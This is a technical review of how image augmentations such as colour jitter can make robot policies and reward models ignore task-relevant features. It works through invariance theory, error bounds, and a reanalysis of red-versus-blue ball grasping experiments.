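# Data Augmentations That Erase Task-Relevant Features in Reward and Policy Learning

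## How augmentation tells a model what to ignore

Data augmentation changes a model's training inputs while keeping the training target or changing it by a fixed rule. In visual learning systems the inputs are camera images, and typical changes are shifting colours, mirroring frames and trimming edges. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) placed a red ball and a blue ball, identical except for colour, in front of a real robot arm and instructed it to pick up the red one. To make the arm's controller robust to changes in lighting, they trained one version of it on images whose colours they had shifted at random, by any amount around the colour circle. Each altered image kept its old target, the recorded movement toward the ball that had been red before the shift. A shift of 120 degrees turns the red ball green and the blue ball red, so some training images paired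 the instruction "red" with a movement toward a green ball while a red-looking ball lay beside it. The controller trained on these images had a success rate of 48.8%, against 78.8% for a version trained without augmentation.

The controller in this example is a policy, a model that maps observations, and often an instruction, to actions. It is also a vision-language-action model, since it takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. A reward model is learned and scores how well a state or behaviour meets the goal, and a policy can be trained to maximize those scores. Augmentation affects both kinds of model in the same way. When an image and its altered copy have the same training target, training pushes the model toward invariance, meaning that its output stays the same when its input is transformed. A related property, equivariance, means that the output changes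 by a matching rule, as when a mirrored image gives a mirrored action.

Invariance to lighting helps the robot arm. The ball's colour, however, is a task-relevant feature, meaning a property of the input that changes which action or reward is correct. Invariance to such a feature is a harmful invariance. The training procedure cannot independently distinguish lighting from ball colour. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) described augmentation as a way of injecting a prior. The term fits because whoever chooses the transform makes an assumption about what matters before learning begins.

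### Three routes into training

The simplest method alters the inputs and leaves the rest of training as it was. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity to minimize as

$$\sum_{i} \ell(h(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \ell(h(x_{i,j}), y_i)$$

where $h$ is the model, $x_i$ an image, $y_i$ its target, $x_{i,j}$ the $j$-th altered copy of the image and $\ell$ the error. Nothing in this sum compares the outputs for the original and the copy with each other. They come to agree only as far as the model fits the shared target on both. How strong the invariance becomes therefore depends on the quality of the fit, on how often training applies the transform and on how wide a range of changes it draws from. In principle a model could even recognize an altered image, say from an oddly coloured table, and go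 on using colour in ordinary ones. The two balls show that this loose pressure can be enough all the same, because Watanabe and colleagues used no other.

In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error, without a list of correct actions to serve as targets. Laskin and colleagues altered the images in the agent's recorded experience and kept the recorded actions and rewards. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with this for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm. PPO weights each recorded action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it. This ratio should be one when the two policies are the same. If the current policy receives an altered image and the old one received the original, the ratio can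 become arbitrarily large, and the estimate that guides learning becomes unsound.

Their remedy was to keep altered images out of the main objective and put them into a penalty:

$$J = J_{\mathrm{PPO}} - \alpha\,(G_\pi + G_V)$$

Here $G_\pi$ measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ between an image and its altered copy, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. $G_V$ is the squared difference between the predictions of future reward for the two images. The weight $\alpha$ directly sets the strength of the invariance. The penalty is zero only when both images give the same output, and it does not depend on whether that output is right. A policy that chose balls by colour would incur the penalty on every altered image that changed its choice, however much reward the choice earned. That reward can outweigh the penalty when $\alpha$ is small, but may not when $\alpha$ is large.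 On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games, Raileanu and colleagues picked the best transform for each game and measured scores on the full range of levels, most of them new to the agent. The average score with the penalty was 138% of plain PPO's, compared with 131% for altered inputs alone, though that gap is smaller than the spread between runs.

Contrastive learning works further upstream, on the encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers for the rest of the network to use. Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, make two altered versions of each observation and encode them as $q$ and $k_+$. They also encode other observations from the same batch as $k_0, k_1, \ldots$ and then minimize

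$$-\log \frac{\exp(q^\top W k_+)}{\exp(q^\top W k_+) + \sum_i \exp(q^\top W k_i)}$$

with $W$ a learned matrix. The fraction grows as the two versions of one observation score higher for similarity than the mismatched pairs do, so the loss pulls matching versions together. A feature that the transform scrambles is of no use for the matching, and the loss gives no incentive to encode it. The pressure is relative, though: a pair need only match better than the alternatives, and traces of the feature can survive. In CURL the reward signal trains the same encoder at the same time and can preserve what the task needs. A designer who trains an encoder with the contrastive loss alone, and then freezes it, has no such safeguard. Once the encoder has dropped a feature, a policy that sees only the encoder's output cannot get it back.

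### Four common transforms

Colour jitter randomly changes hue, saturation, brightness or contrast. It is meant to teach a model to ignore variation caused by lamps, weather and camera settings. *One View, One Action* (2026), which trains vision-language-action models, varies brightness, contrast and saturation to reduce reliance on fixed lighting and colour conditions. *MolmoB0T* (2026) adds blur and random greyscale conversion to transfer policies from a simulator to real robots.

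A mirror flip swaps left and right. It is mainly used in image classification, where the direction a cat faces doesn't change the fact that it is a cat. Flipping also doubles the number of training images without requiring new photographs.

A random crop cuts a window out of the frame at a random place, and a random shift pads the border and moves the picture by a few pixels. Both are meant to keep the model from depending on exactly where things appear in the frame, which changes whenever someone nudges the camera. Crops also discard the edges. Ma and colleagues consider this harmless in most simulated robot-control tasks, because the robot is at the centre of the image and the edges hold only background. *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026), which studies policies that learn by copying demonstrations, uses random cropping as the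 baseline in every experiment and adds the other augmentations to it.

Texture randomization changes the patterns and colours of surfaces so that a policy does not learn to depend on how a simulator's tables and walls look. It is usually part of domain randomization, which varies a simulator's properties, such as textures, lighting and colours, during training so that the model works in the real world. Ma and colleagues distinguish this from augmentation in the narrow sense, which can change an image only after the simulator has drawn it. A simulator can recolour the table without changing the ball, while an image filter usually changes both. For example, random convolution recolours everything in an image by passing it through a small network layer with random weights.

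### Why designers use them

Before 2020, reinforcement learning from camera images was slow and prone to overfitting, meaning that a model fits accidents of its training data. Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, showed the problem by training a standard algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, with image encoders of 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters. Larger encoders did worse. When the researchers randomly shifted the images by up to four pixels, encoders of all sizes performed about equally well and much better than before. Their full method, DrQ, also averages its estimates of future reward over several shifted copies of an image. With limited training on 26 Atari games, a simple version of DrQ raised the median score from 0.058 to 0.268, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1.

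Laskin and colleagues' method, RAD, adds augmentation without changing the learning algorithm. Augmentation alone raised the scores of Soft Actor-Critic fourfold on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of tasks in which simulated bodies must balance and move. Most of the gain came from crops and shifts. On a task where a two-legged figure must walk, random cropping scored 920, while flips scored 223 and colour jitter 194. CURL, which appeared in the same year, had median scores 1.9 times those of the best earlier method on the control suite and 1.2 times on Atari. Those ratios compare whole algorithms, so they do not isolate the effect of augmentation.

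Even in these early results, the benefit depended on the task. In BigFish, one of the Procgen games, Laskin and colleagues measured a score of 4.3 without augmentation, 6.7 with crops and 1.5 with colour jitter. *Learning Better with Less* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later varied the "hardness" of a transform, defined as the return of a policy trained on clean images divided by its return when the images are altered. Learning got steeply worse as hardness rose, and past a certain point augmentation was worse than none. Hardness measures how much a transform disturbs a policy, but not whether the policy should have been using the disturbed feature.

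Image augmentation remains routine in robot policies. In *REKI* (2026), a recent vision-language-action model, turning it off lowered the success rate by more than 20 percentage points when the camera viewpoint changed. Leaving out a single type of transform can also hurt performance. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) varied object positions, the surroundings and the wording of instructions, but not object textures and colours. Their policy did worst on a set of tasks with changed object appearance, and they consider this consistent with that omission.

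### When a transform is safe

Kostrikov and colleagues gave the condition for safe use a name and a formula. A transform $f$ is "optimality invariant" if

$$Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, \nu), a)$$

for every state $s$, every action $a$ and every setting $\nu$ of the transform, such as the size of a shift. $Q(s,a)$ stands for the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Every action must be exactly as good after the change as before it. The same condition carries over to models that learn from fixed targets: the correct action, or the correct reward, has to be the same for the altered input as for the original. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that transforms from computer vision often fail this in reinforcement learning. Raileanu and colleagues give the mirror flip as their example, since it reverses the rewards for moving left and moving right.

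A transform that changes the correct answer is still usable if the designer knows how the answer changes and updates the target to match. When REKI's developers mirror training data, they flip the images, reflect the robot's recorded state and actions through the same plane, swap the two arms of a two-armed robot and mark the instruction as mirrored. In *GenPA* (2026), which trains an image generator as a robot policy, whether the target changes depends on the transform. When the model has to predict depth, crops and rotations apply to both the camera image and the target depth map, while colour changes apply only to the image, because colour does not affect how far away anything is.

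Singh and Kanjilal go further and move the objects themselves in a simulator. They express the gripper's recorded path relative to the object it acts on, then apply that path to the object's new position and angle. They run every new demonstration in the simulator and keep it only if the robot completes the task. They move objects only slightly when the instruction depends on where the objects are. For example, if the instruction is to take the bowl next to the plate, that description would no longer fit the bowl after it was moved across the table.

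A designer cannot tell whether a transform is safe by looking at images alone, because safety also depends on the instruction. Any colour change that leaves the ball visible is safe for "pick up the ball", but some of these changes are unsafe for "pick up the red ball". If a policy takes instructions, a transform has to be safe for every instruction the policy will receive. Suppose a scene contains two balls, only one of them red, that differ in colour but not in brightness. Greyscale conversion makes a scene with the red ball on the left indistinguishable from one with the red ball on the right, although the correct movements differ. This pair of scenes is a collision, meaning two inputs with different correct answers that a transform makes indistinguishable.

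The range of a transform matters as much as its type. Watanabe and colleagues took the default settings of LeRobot, a popular software library for robot learning, and widened the maximum hue shift from 18 degrees in either direction to 180. A shift of up to 18 degrees keeps a red ball far from blue, but it can give red and orange balls the same hue. Red and orange are only about 30 degrees apart on the colour circle, so they match when each is shifted 15 degrees toward the other.

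## What a wrong invariance costs

The orbit of an input is the set of all inputs that a family of transforms can produce from it. For example, if the family consists of all hue shifts, the orbit of a photograph contains that photograph in every hue. A model that is invariant to the family must give the same output for every input in an orbit.

Large orbits help when the invariance is right. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) considers the case where altered examples occur in the world exactly as often as the originals. In that case, averaging an estimate over the orbit leaves its expected value unchanged and never increases its variance. But when an orbit contains a collision, some altered examples have the wrong target, and the harm depends on how common those examples are.

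### Total dissent

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compares the symmetry of a model with the symmetry of the true answers. For an input $x$ that occurs in practice and a transform $g$, the model's equivariance is correct if the transformed input $gx$ also occurs and its correct answer is the one the model's symmetry implies. It is incorrect if $gx$ occurs but has a different correct answer, and extrinsic if $gx$ never occurs. Invariance is the special case in which the implied answer is the original one. If a digit classifier is invariant to turning the image upside down, that invariance is correct for a 0, which remains a 0, incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9, and extrinsic for a 4, which becomes a shape that isn't a digit.

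Only incorrect equivariance makes errors unavoidable. For an invariant classifier, Wang and colleagues measure the damage within one orbit $Gx$ by its total dissent,

$$k(Gx) = \min_{y} \int_{Gx} p(z)\,\mathbf{1}[f(z) \neq y]\,dz$$

where $f(z)$ is the correct answer for input $z$, $p(z)$ is how often $z$ occurs, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the probability of all inputs in the orbit whose correct answer differs from the most common one. The error rate of any invariant model $h$ then satisfies

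$$\mathrm{err}(h) \geq \int_F k(Gx)\,dx$$

where $F$ contains one representative of each orbit, so that every orbit counts once.

An invariant model gives the same answer for every input in an orbit, so it is wrong on every input that needs a different one. Its error on the orbit is smallest when it gives the most common correct answer, and that error is $k(Gx)$. Summing these minimum errors over all orbits proves the bound. The proof assumes that the model is exactly invariant and that each input occurs as often at test time as in training. A sufficiently flexible invariant model can reach the bound, but more data or a larger network cannot reduce the error below it.

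Suppose an augmentation recolours each of two balls independently, and the instruction is always to pick up the red one. The augmentation can turn a scene with red on the left and blue on the right into one with the colours swapped, so an invariant policy must reach to the same side in both. If the two arrangements are equally common, it fails at least 50% of the time. If red is on the left in 80% of scenes, the minimum failure rate falls to 20%, which a policy reaches by always going left. This policy fails whenever the red ball is on the right, even though its overall success rate is 80%.

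Wang and colleagues checked the bound on printed digits, using a network that was invariant to quarter turns and reflections. Sixes and nines make up a fifth of the digits and the network should get half of them wrong, so its accuracy should be at most 90%. It scored 92.5%, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary network. The researchers suspect that it exceeded the bound because in some fonts a rotated 9 is not quite a 6. If so, the bound was too low because it assumed that the two digits match exactly, and a designer who estimates dissent by hand can make the same mistake.

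They also tested robot policies whose movements mirror whenever the scene does. Mirroring is correct when the task is to stack a triangle on a cube, but wrong when it is to push a red cube left and a yellow triangle right. If stacking makes up a share $c$ of the tasks, such a policy's success rate can be at most $0.5 + 0.5c$. The mirrored policy stayed close to that limit at every mixture of tasks, while an ordinary network's success rate hardly changed.

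A wrong invariance can also distort a model's confidence. A model is calibrated if, for instance, it is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. In *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions*, Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025) found that models whose symmetry did not match the data were less well calibrated. They were also worse at separating uncertainty due to their own limits from randomness in the data. This fits the example of the two balls, where removing colour makes demonstrations of picking up the red one indistinguishable from random choices.

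### Removed and discouraged information

Shifting the hue of the whole image has a different effect from recolouring each ball. Red is at 0 degrees on the colour circle and blue is at 240, so the hue changes from the left ball to the right one by 240 degrees if red is on the left and by 120 degrees if blue is. The shift moves both hues equally and preserves this difference, so the two arrangements are in different orbits and their total dissent is zero. A policy could be perfectly invariant to the shift and still always pick up the red ball, by choosing the ball whose hue is 120 degrees further round the circle than the other's.

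Augmentation can harm a feature in two ways. It can remove information by making scenes that need different answers look identical. It can also discourage the model from using the feature, by making it harder to learn or less rewarding to use, even though the altered images still determine the answer. More data or a better training method may fix the second problem, but the first can be fixed only by changing the transform or giving the model another input.

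Which of the two applies depends on the scenes the policy will face. Suppose the robot must also pick the red ball out of a red and green pair. A hue shift of 120 degrees turns a scene with red on the left and blue on the right into one with green on the left and red on the right. Both scenes now occur, and their correct answers differ. In Wang and colleagues' terms, adding a green ball has turned extrinsic equivariance into incorrect equivariance, and the lowest possible error on these two scenes rises from zero to 50% if they are equally common. The exception is when something else in view has a known colour, such as the robot's own arm, because the policy can then work out the shift and undo it.

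A wrong invariance can also hurt performance when it discourages a policy from using information without erasing it. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues again had the robot push a red cube left and a yellow triangle right, but now marked the two sides of the workspace with shades of grey. They divided the grey scale into ten bins and drew the left side's shade from the odd-numbered bins and the right side's from the even-numbered ones. Mirror images of these scenes never occurred, so there were no collisions and the bound was zero. Even so, the mirrored policy succeeded in 71.5% of trials, against 99.5% for an ordinary network. The ordinary network could use left and right directly, whereas the mirrored one had to learn which shades belonged to which side.

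Wang and colleagues consider four points in space whose labels depend only on whether the third coordinate is positive. A linear classifier separates them easily. If it has to ignore the sign of that coordinate, it must predict the label from the other two, and it can then get at most three of the four right. The other two coordinates still determine the label, but not through a rule that a linear classifier can express. However, Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that extrinsic equivariance can improve performance.

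The colour-augmented robot of Watanabe and colleagues is probably a case of discouraged information, at least in part. Its success rate of 48.8% is about what it would get by guessing between two balls, even though shifting the hue of the whole image preserves the directed difference in hue between them. The case is not clear-cut, because they also varied saturation, down to a level that leaves no colour.

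Augmented models also differ from exactly invariant ones. In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), a model with the wrong built-in symmetry did worse than a model with none. With the right symmetry, models augmented only during training never reached the performance target for symmetry groups of three or more elements. When their outputs were also averaged over the orbit at test time, they matched the exactly symmetric model. The bound is therefore a firm limit for models with a built-in invariance, but for augmented models it is better read as the error that training pushes toward.

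### When the range is limited

Orbits describe most augmentations poorly, because most augmentations draw from a limited range. A model exactly invariant to hue shifts of up to 18 degrees would be invariant to all hue shifts, since small shifts add up to large ones. Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) make the same point about brightness in *Feature Dropout*. Repeated brightness shifts turn any picture all black or all white, so exact invariance would require the same answer for every image. In practice, training applies one shift at a time, so it is more useful to ask how often a single shift makes two goals look alike.

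Take a single object that is equally likely to have either of two hues, $D$ degrees apart, where each hue calls for a different action. The augmentation shifts the hue by a random amount, uniformly distributed between $-w$ and $+w$. Each original hue then produces a band of altered hues $2w$ wide. If $D$ is at least $2w$, the bands do not overlap and the policy can always tell which hue it started from. If $D$ is smaller, they overlap over $2w - D$ degrees. A share $(2w-D)/2w$ of the altered images falls in the overlap, where both originals are equally likely and even the best policy is wrong half the time. The lowest possible error on altered images is therefore

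$$\frac{2w - D}{4w}$$

For red and orange, about 30 degrees apart, and a maximum shift of 18 degrees, the error is $6/72$, or 8.3%. The formula holds until the bands also meet on the far side of the colour circle. With shifts of up to 180 degrees, every hue is equally likely whatever the original, and the error is 50%.

This error occurs on altered images, but the robot will see unaltered ones. With $w = 18$, the overlap covers only hues between 12 and 18 degrees from red. An unaltered red object lies outside that range, so a policy that fits its training data perfectly would still recognize it. Unaltered images become ambiguous only when $w$ exceeds $D$, because a shifted orange object can then look exactly like an unshifted red one, and training does not favor the correct answer.

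| Largest shift, for hues 30° apart | Lowest possible error on altered images | Unaltered images ambiguous? |
|---|---|---|
| 14.4° | 0% | No |
| 18° | 8.3% | No |
| 45° | 33.3% | Yes |
| 180° | 50% | Yes |

*GenPA* shifts hue by between −0.04 and 0.04, the smallest range in the table if these figures are fractions of the colour circle, as is usual in image software. Red and orange remain separable at that setting. The calculation is optimistic in assuming that the policy learns the boundary between the bands perfectly. If lamps in the real workspace also shift hues by up to $w$, the bands overlap there too, and the policy would make these errors even without augmentation.

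A narrow range also has a drawback. In *The geometry of invariant learning*, Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) analyse the largest change that a family of transforms can make to an input. When this change is small, the model stays close to the real data but depends more on the particular examples it has seen. When it is large, the model depends less on those examples, but the altered data drift away from the real data. They conclude that moderate ranges give the best balance, and their experiments support this for small rotations and translations of simple images. However, they measure change by the distance between inputs, and a change that is small by this measure can still cross the boundary between two goals.

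Building in a slightly wrong symmetry can still improve a model's predictions. *Certified World Models* (2026) trained models to predict motion in a simulated physical system from examples covering only a wedge of directions, then tested them in all directions. When the system was perfectly symmetric under rotation, the model with rotational symmetry built in predicted 68 to 320 times better outside the wedge than the model without it. Its error grew smoothly as the system became less symmetric. It kept its advantage up to a measured asymmetry of about 0.01 to 0.06, depending on the run, and did worse than the other model beyond that. These thresholds depend on how little data the model without built-in symmetry has, so they do not transfer to camera images.

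### When rewards add up over time

So far each error has been a single wrong answer. In reinforcement learning, the value of an action includes everything that follows it, so an error in one place can affect choices elsewhere. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, study this by replacing the true environment with its closest symmetric counterpart. The counterpart's reward is an average over the transforms,

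$$R_E(s,a) = \int_G R_N(gs, ga)\,d\mu(g)$$

where $R_N$ is the true reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu$ gives every transform $g$ equal weight. They average the probabilities of the next state in the same way.

Suppose picking up the red ball gives a reward of +1, picking up the blue ball gives −1, and the transform swaps the two colours. Reaching left then gives +1 in one version of the scene and −1 in the other, so it averages 0, as does reaching right. The learner has no basis for preferring either action, and more training does not help because the two rewards cancel in every pair of scenes.

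Chang and colleagues weight the versions equally, whereas a learner fits them in proportion to how often they occur. Wang and colleagues show that, when a model minimizes squared error, the best invariant output is the weighted mean of the correct outputs in the orbit. If red is on the left 80% of the time, the learned reward is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ for reaching left and −0.6 for reaching right. A policy trained on this reward firmly prefers the left, even in scenes where reaching left earns −1. Averaging can also produce actions that are never correct. If a policy predicts hand movements by minimizing squared error and both arrangements are equally common, it averages a reach to the left with a reach to the right, and the hand ends up between the balls.

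To see how such errors accumulate, Chang and colleagues bound the error in a single step by

$$\delta(s,a) = \epsilon_R(s,a) + 2\gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P(s,a)$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is the difference between the true and averaged rewards, and $\epsilon_P$ measures how far apart the two predictions of the next state are, from 0 to 1. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest total future reward possible. The gap between the true and the symmetric action values is then at most

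$$\|Q_N^* - Q_E^*\|_\infty \leq \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

where the double bars stand for the largest absolute value over all states and actions. The reasoning is that the gap at any step is at most the error of that step plus $\gamma$ times the gap at the next one. Writing $g$ for the largest gap gives $g \leq \|\delta\|_\infty + \gamma g$, and rearranging gives the result.

Swapping the balls' colours does not change how they move, so $\epsilon_P$ is zero and $\epsilon_R$ is 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Chang and colleagues use in their grid-world experiments, the bound is 100. The gap would be 100 if the robot faced this choice at every step forever, but it is only 1 if the episode ends after one pick. The bound is loose in the second case because it assumes the worst error at every future step, even if the robot never faces the choice again.

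Errors about the next state make such bounds even looser. Lobel and Parr (2024) explain why for a closely related result in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The standard proof adds up the probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states at each step, and the total can exceed 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and 5% of the probability misplaced per step, the standard bound on the value error is 495, although no value can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr's exact worst case is about 83. When only the rewards are wrong, their formula reduces to the familiar $\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$, which is therefore the exact worst case.

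A value gap also does not always reduce reward. If averaging lowers the value of every action by the same amount, the robot's choices don't change. Lobel and Parr show that a policy that is optimal in the wrong environment loses at most twice the value gap when used in the right one, though the actual loss may be smaller.

Chang and colleagues tested an agent that walks to a goal in a grid, using fixed obstacles to break the rotational symmetry. Value errors were largest where an obstacle overlapped its own rotated image, but they also spread to the surrounding cells, and the symmetric learner chose poor moves there. As the researchers added obstacles, this learner's performance fell much faster than that of the other methods, including one with a learned gate that switches the symmetry off where it fails.

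### Destroying features on purpose

Despite these problems, Tamkin and colleagues argue that a transform can help by sometimes destroying a feature that matters, at least in contrastive learning. In their account, an encoder tends to rely on whichever feature makes matching easiest and neglect the rest, so it has to learn others as well if the augmentation sometimes destroys that feature. They call this feature dropout.

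They tested the idea on photographs with a second object drawn on top, such as a handwritten digit, so that each image supported two classification tasks. They trained one encoder with standard augmentations and another with a viewmaker network, which learns to alter images to make matching as hard as possible, within a limit on the total change. Although the viewmaker often obscured the digit, classifiers trained on its encoder identified the digit with 94.3% accuracy, against 86.7% for the standard augmentations, and the photograph's subject with 69.3%, against 58.8%. With letters in place of digits, the viewmaker did better on the letters (96.9% against 94.1%) but worse on the photographs (71.9% against 74.8%).

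Tamkin and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for a linear model. Adding noise to one feature makes the next training step improve the other features more than it otherwise would, provided that the noised feature is already partly learned, the others are not yet learned well, and some further conditions hold. In simulations, the noised feature itself did slightly worse. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is narrow, since they used four artificial datasets and their theory covers only linear models.

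This may carry over only partly to a policy with one task. Picking up the red ball requires both its colour and its position. Occasionally removing colour might help if the policy relied on it so heavily that it never learned to locate the ball accurately, but the policy still needs colour to do the task. Training directly on altered images can also teach the policy wrong actions, because it learns from each image's target action even when the alteration has made that action wrong. Contrastive learning avoids this problem because the encoder has no target actions, and in Tamkin and colleagues' experiments, separate classifiers later learned from correct labels which features to use.

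The argument also holds only if the augmentation leaves the feature intact some of the time, and for a policy we can state exactly how often. Suppose an augmentation swaps the two balls' colours in a share $q$ of the training images and keeps the original targets. The ball that looks red is then the correct one in a share $1-q$ of the images. If $q is below one half, a policy that fits the data well still chooses red. At one half, colour carries no information, and above that the policy learns to choose blue. GenPA's developers adjust colours in only about 49% of camera images, and their small hue shifts are far from swapping red and blue, so their policy still has plenty of evidence about colour.

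A policy that could tell which images had been altered might still use colour in the unaltered ones, but it cannot always tell. A colour-shifted image of a red ball and a blue ball can look like an unaltered photograph of a green ball and a red ball.

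## Colour jitter when the goal is defined by colour

Colour jitter combines several adjustments, and some do much more harm than others when the goal is defined by colour, as in "the red ball". Image software often describes a pixel by its hue (an angle on the colour circle), saturation (from grey to fully vivid) and brightness.

### What each adjustment does to a colour

A hue shift adds the same angle to every pixel's hue, so the image is still in colour, but colour no longer reliably identifies the target. If the shift is uniformly random over the whole colour circle, a red ball is closer to green or blue than to red in two thirds of the images.

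Saturation jitter multiplies the saturation of every pixel by a random factor. At a factor of zero the image is grey, and no later step can recover the hues. Some colours can still differ in lightness, because the usual greyscale formula gives red more weight than blue, so pure red becomes a lighter grey than pure blue. Large factors can turn pale colours into saturated ones. A pink with the hue of red and a quarter of its saturation becomes plain red at a factor of four.

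Brightness jitter can turn one colour into another when the two differ mainly in how dark they are, as orange and brown do. Contrast jitter moves each pixel toward or away from the image's average grey, which removes colour only when the contrast factor is close to zero.

Watanabe and colleagues shifted hue by any angle and multiplied saturation by 0 to 4, brightness by 0.2 to 3 and contrast by 0.8 to 1.2, drawing each factor uniformly from its range. Their hue, saturation and brightness ranges were wider than LeRobot's defaults, which are 0.5 to 1.5 for saturation and 0.8 to 1.2 for brightness. Only about 2.5% of saturation draws leave an object with less than a tenth of its original saturation, so nearly all the altered images were still in colour, but most had the wrong hues.

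### A defence that looked successful

The jitter was meant to protect robots from changes in lighting. To test how much they needed this protection, Watanabe and colleagues added a spotlight to LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, and used an automatic search to find the colour, intensity, height and beam width that hurt performance most. They trained SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, with and without jitter and ran 500 episodes on each of three sets of tasks. The model trained without jitter succeeded in 81.2%, 89.4% and 58.4% of episodes under normal light, and in none under the worst spotlight. The model trained with jitter succeeded in 78.8%, 93.2% and 47.2% under an optimized spotlight, close to its results in normal light.

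They then converted the camera images to greyscale at test time, without retraining either model:

| LIBERO task set | No jitter, colour | No jitter, grey | Jitter, colour | Jitter, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 81.2% | 0.0% | 79.4% | 80.1% |
| Object | 89.4% | 10.0% | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| LIBERO-10 | 58.4% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 47.8% |

The model trained with jitter did about as well without colour as with it. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that it had learned to discard colour and rely on shape and position.

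The test is a useful warning, but it provides limited evidence. The model without jitter may have failed as much because grey images looked unlike its training data as because it relied on colour to identify objects. Its 0% success rate is lower than one would expect if it had only mixed up a few objects. The other model's high scores show that it could do these tasks without colour, but not whether it could use colour when a task required it. To test this, the researchers needed a task that could not be solved using shape and position alone.

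### Choosing between two balls

For this they used the real robot arm and the red and blue balls. They recorded 240 demonstrations covering every arrangement of the two balls over four positions, so position didn't indicate which ball an instruction referred to. They fine-tuned each model on these demonstrations and ran 80 trials, 40 for each colour. They trained one version without jitter, one with full jitter, and one with the same jitter ranges for everything except hue, which they left unchanged. They call this last method ChromaGuard.

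Fixing hue raised the success rate to 95.0%, above even the 78.8% of the version without jitter. Watanabe and colleagues also give the share of failures in which the robot grasped the wrong ball, which makes it possible to reconstruct the counts. With full jitter, 48.8% of 80 trials is 39 successes, leaving 41 failures. The robot took the wrong ball in 90.2% of those, or 37. In the 76 trials that ended with either the right ball delivered or the wrong one in the gripper, it was right 39 times, or 51%. Repeating the calculation for the other versions, and for a larger model called π0.5, gives:

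| Model and training | Success | Wrong ball | Other failure | Right ball, as a share of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, no jitter | 63 | 2 | 15 | 97% |
| SmolVLA, full jitter | 39 | 37 | 4 | 51% |
| SmolVLA, hue fixed | 76 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| π0.5, no jitter | 38 | 35 | 7 | 52% |
| π0.5, full jitter | 32 | 38 | 10 | 46% |
| π0.5, hue fixed | 41 | 39 | 0 | 51% |

With full jitter, SmolVLA chose between the balls at chance but handled them better. Failures other than choosing the wrong ball, such as missed grasps, fell from 15 to 4, and stayed at 4 when the jitter left hue unchanged. The rest of the jitter apparently made the robot's movements more reliable, while the hue shift left it unable to pick the right target. An overall success rate combines these two effects and so understates both.

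The same pattern appeared under a coloured spotlight. Without jitter, the robot succeeded in 17 trials, took the wrong ball in 14 and failed in some other way in 49. Full jitter cut the other failures to 10 but raised the number of wrong balls to 40. With hue fixed, the robot succeeded in 71 trials and took the wrong ball in only 2, although its training had never included a hue shift.

These results suggest that the jitter mainly discouraged the robot from using colour information, rather than removing it. The version with hue fixed also trained on images with little or no saturation, yet it never took the wrong ball in normal light. The occasional grey image was therefore not enough to cause the damage, and the hue shift made the difference.

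Watanabe and colleagues kept SmolVLA's vision encoder frozen throughout training, so the jitter could not have changed its output for a given image. This contradicts their description of the jitter as turning the encoder into something like a greyscale processor. The parts of the model that turn the encoder's output into movements must have learned to ignore colour, and retraining those parts on images with correct hues might be enough to restore the model's use of colour.

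### How far the result reaches

With 80 trials, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 69% to 86% without jitter and 38% to 60% with it. They do not overlap, so chance variation between trials is unlikely to explain the drop. However, the intervals do not account for differences between training runs, which can also be large. The single-ball task had only 40 trials per condition, and its success rates under normal light (67.5% without jitter, 77.5% with full jitter and 85.0% with hue fixed) are too close to rank the methods.

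π0.5 adds little evidence either way. It chose between the balls at chance even without jitter, so jitter had no colour skill to destroy. Watanabe and colleagues suspect its original training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Policies*, noticed the same weakness independently: policies they trained from π0.5 hardly responded to whether the instruction named a red block or a blue one. They suspect the architecture, in which about 20 pieces of text compete for influence with about 512 pieces of image. As a remedy, they added a direct connection that feeds the averaged instruction into the part of the model that produces actions. They give no success rates with and without it, so neither explanation has had a proper test. Their observation does suggest that a robot can see colour perfectly well and still fail to connect it to the instruction. A chance-level choice is evidence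 against an augmentation only if the same model chooses well without it.

The range of the jitter is a more important limit, since few designers would shift hue by 180 degrees. Watanabe and colleagues did train a variant of ChromaGuard with narrower ranges, using LeRobot's default limits for saturation and brightness. It succeeded in 82.5% of 40 trials in normal light and never took the wrong ball. But their description mentions no narrower range for hue, which implies that hue stayed fixed. If so, the default hue shift of up to 18 degrees remains untested on red and blue balls, and on the harder case of red and orange ones.

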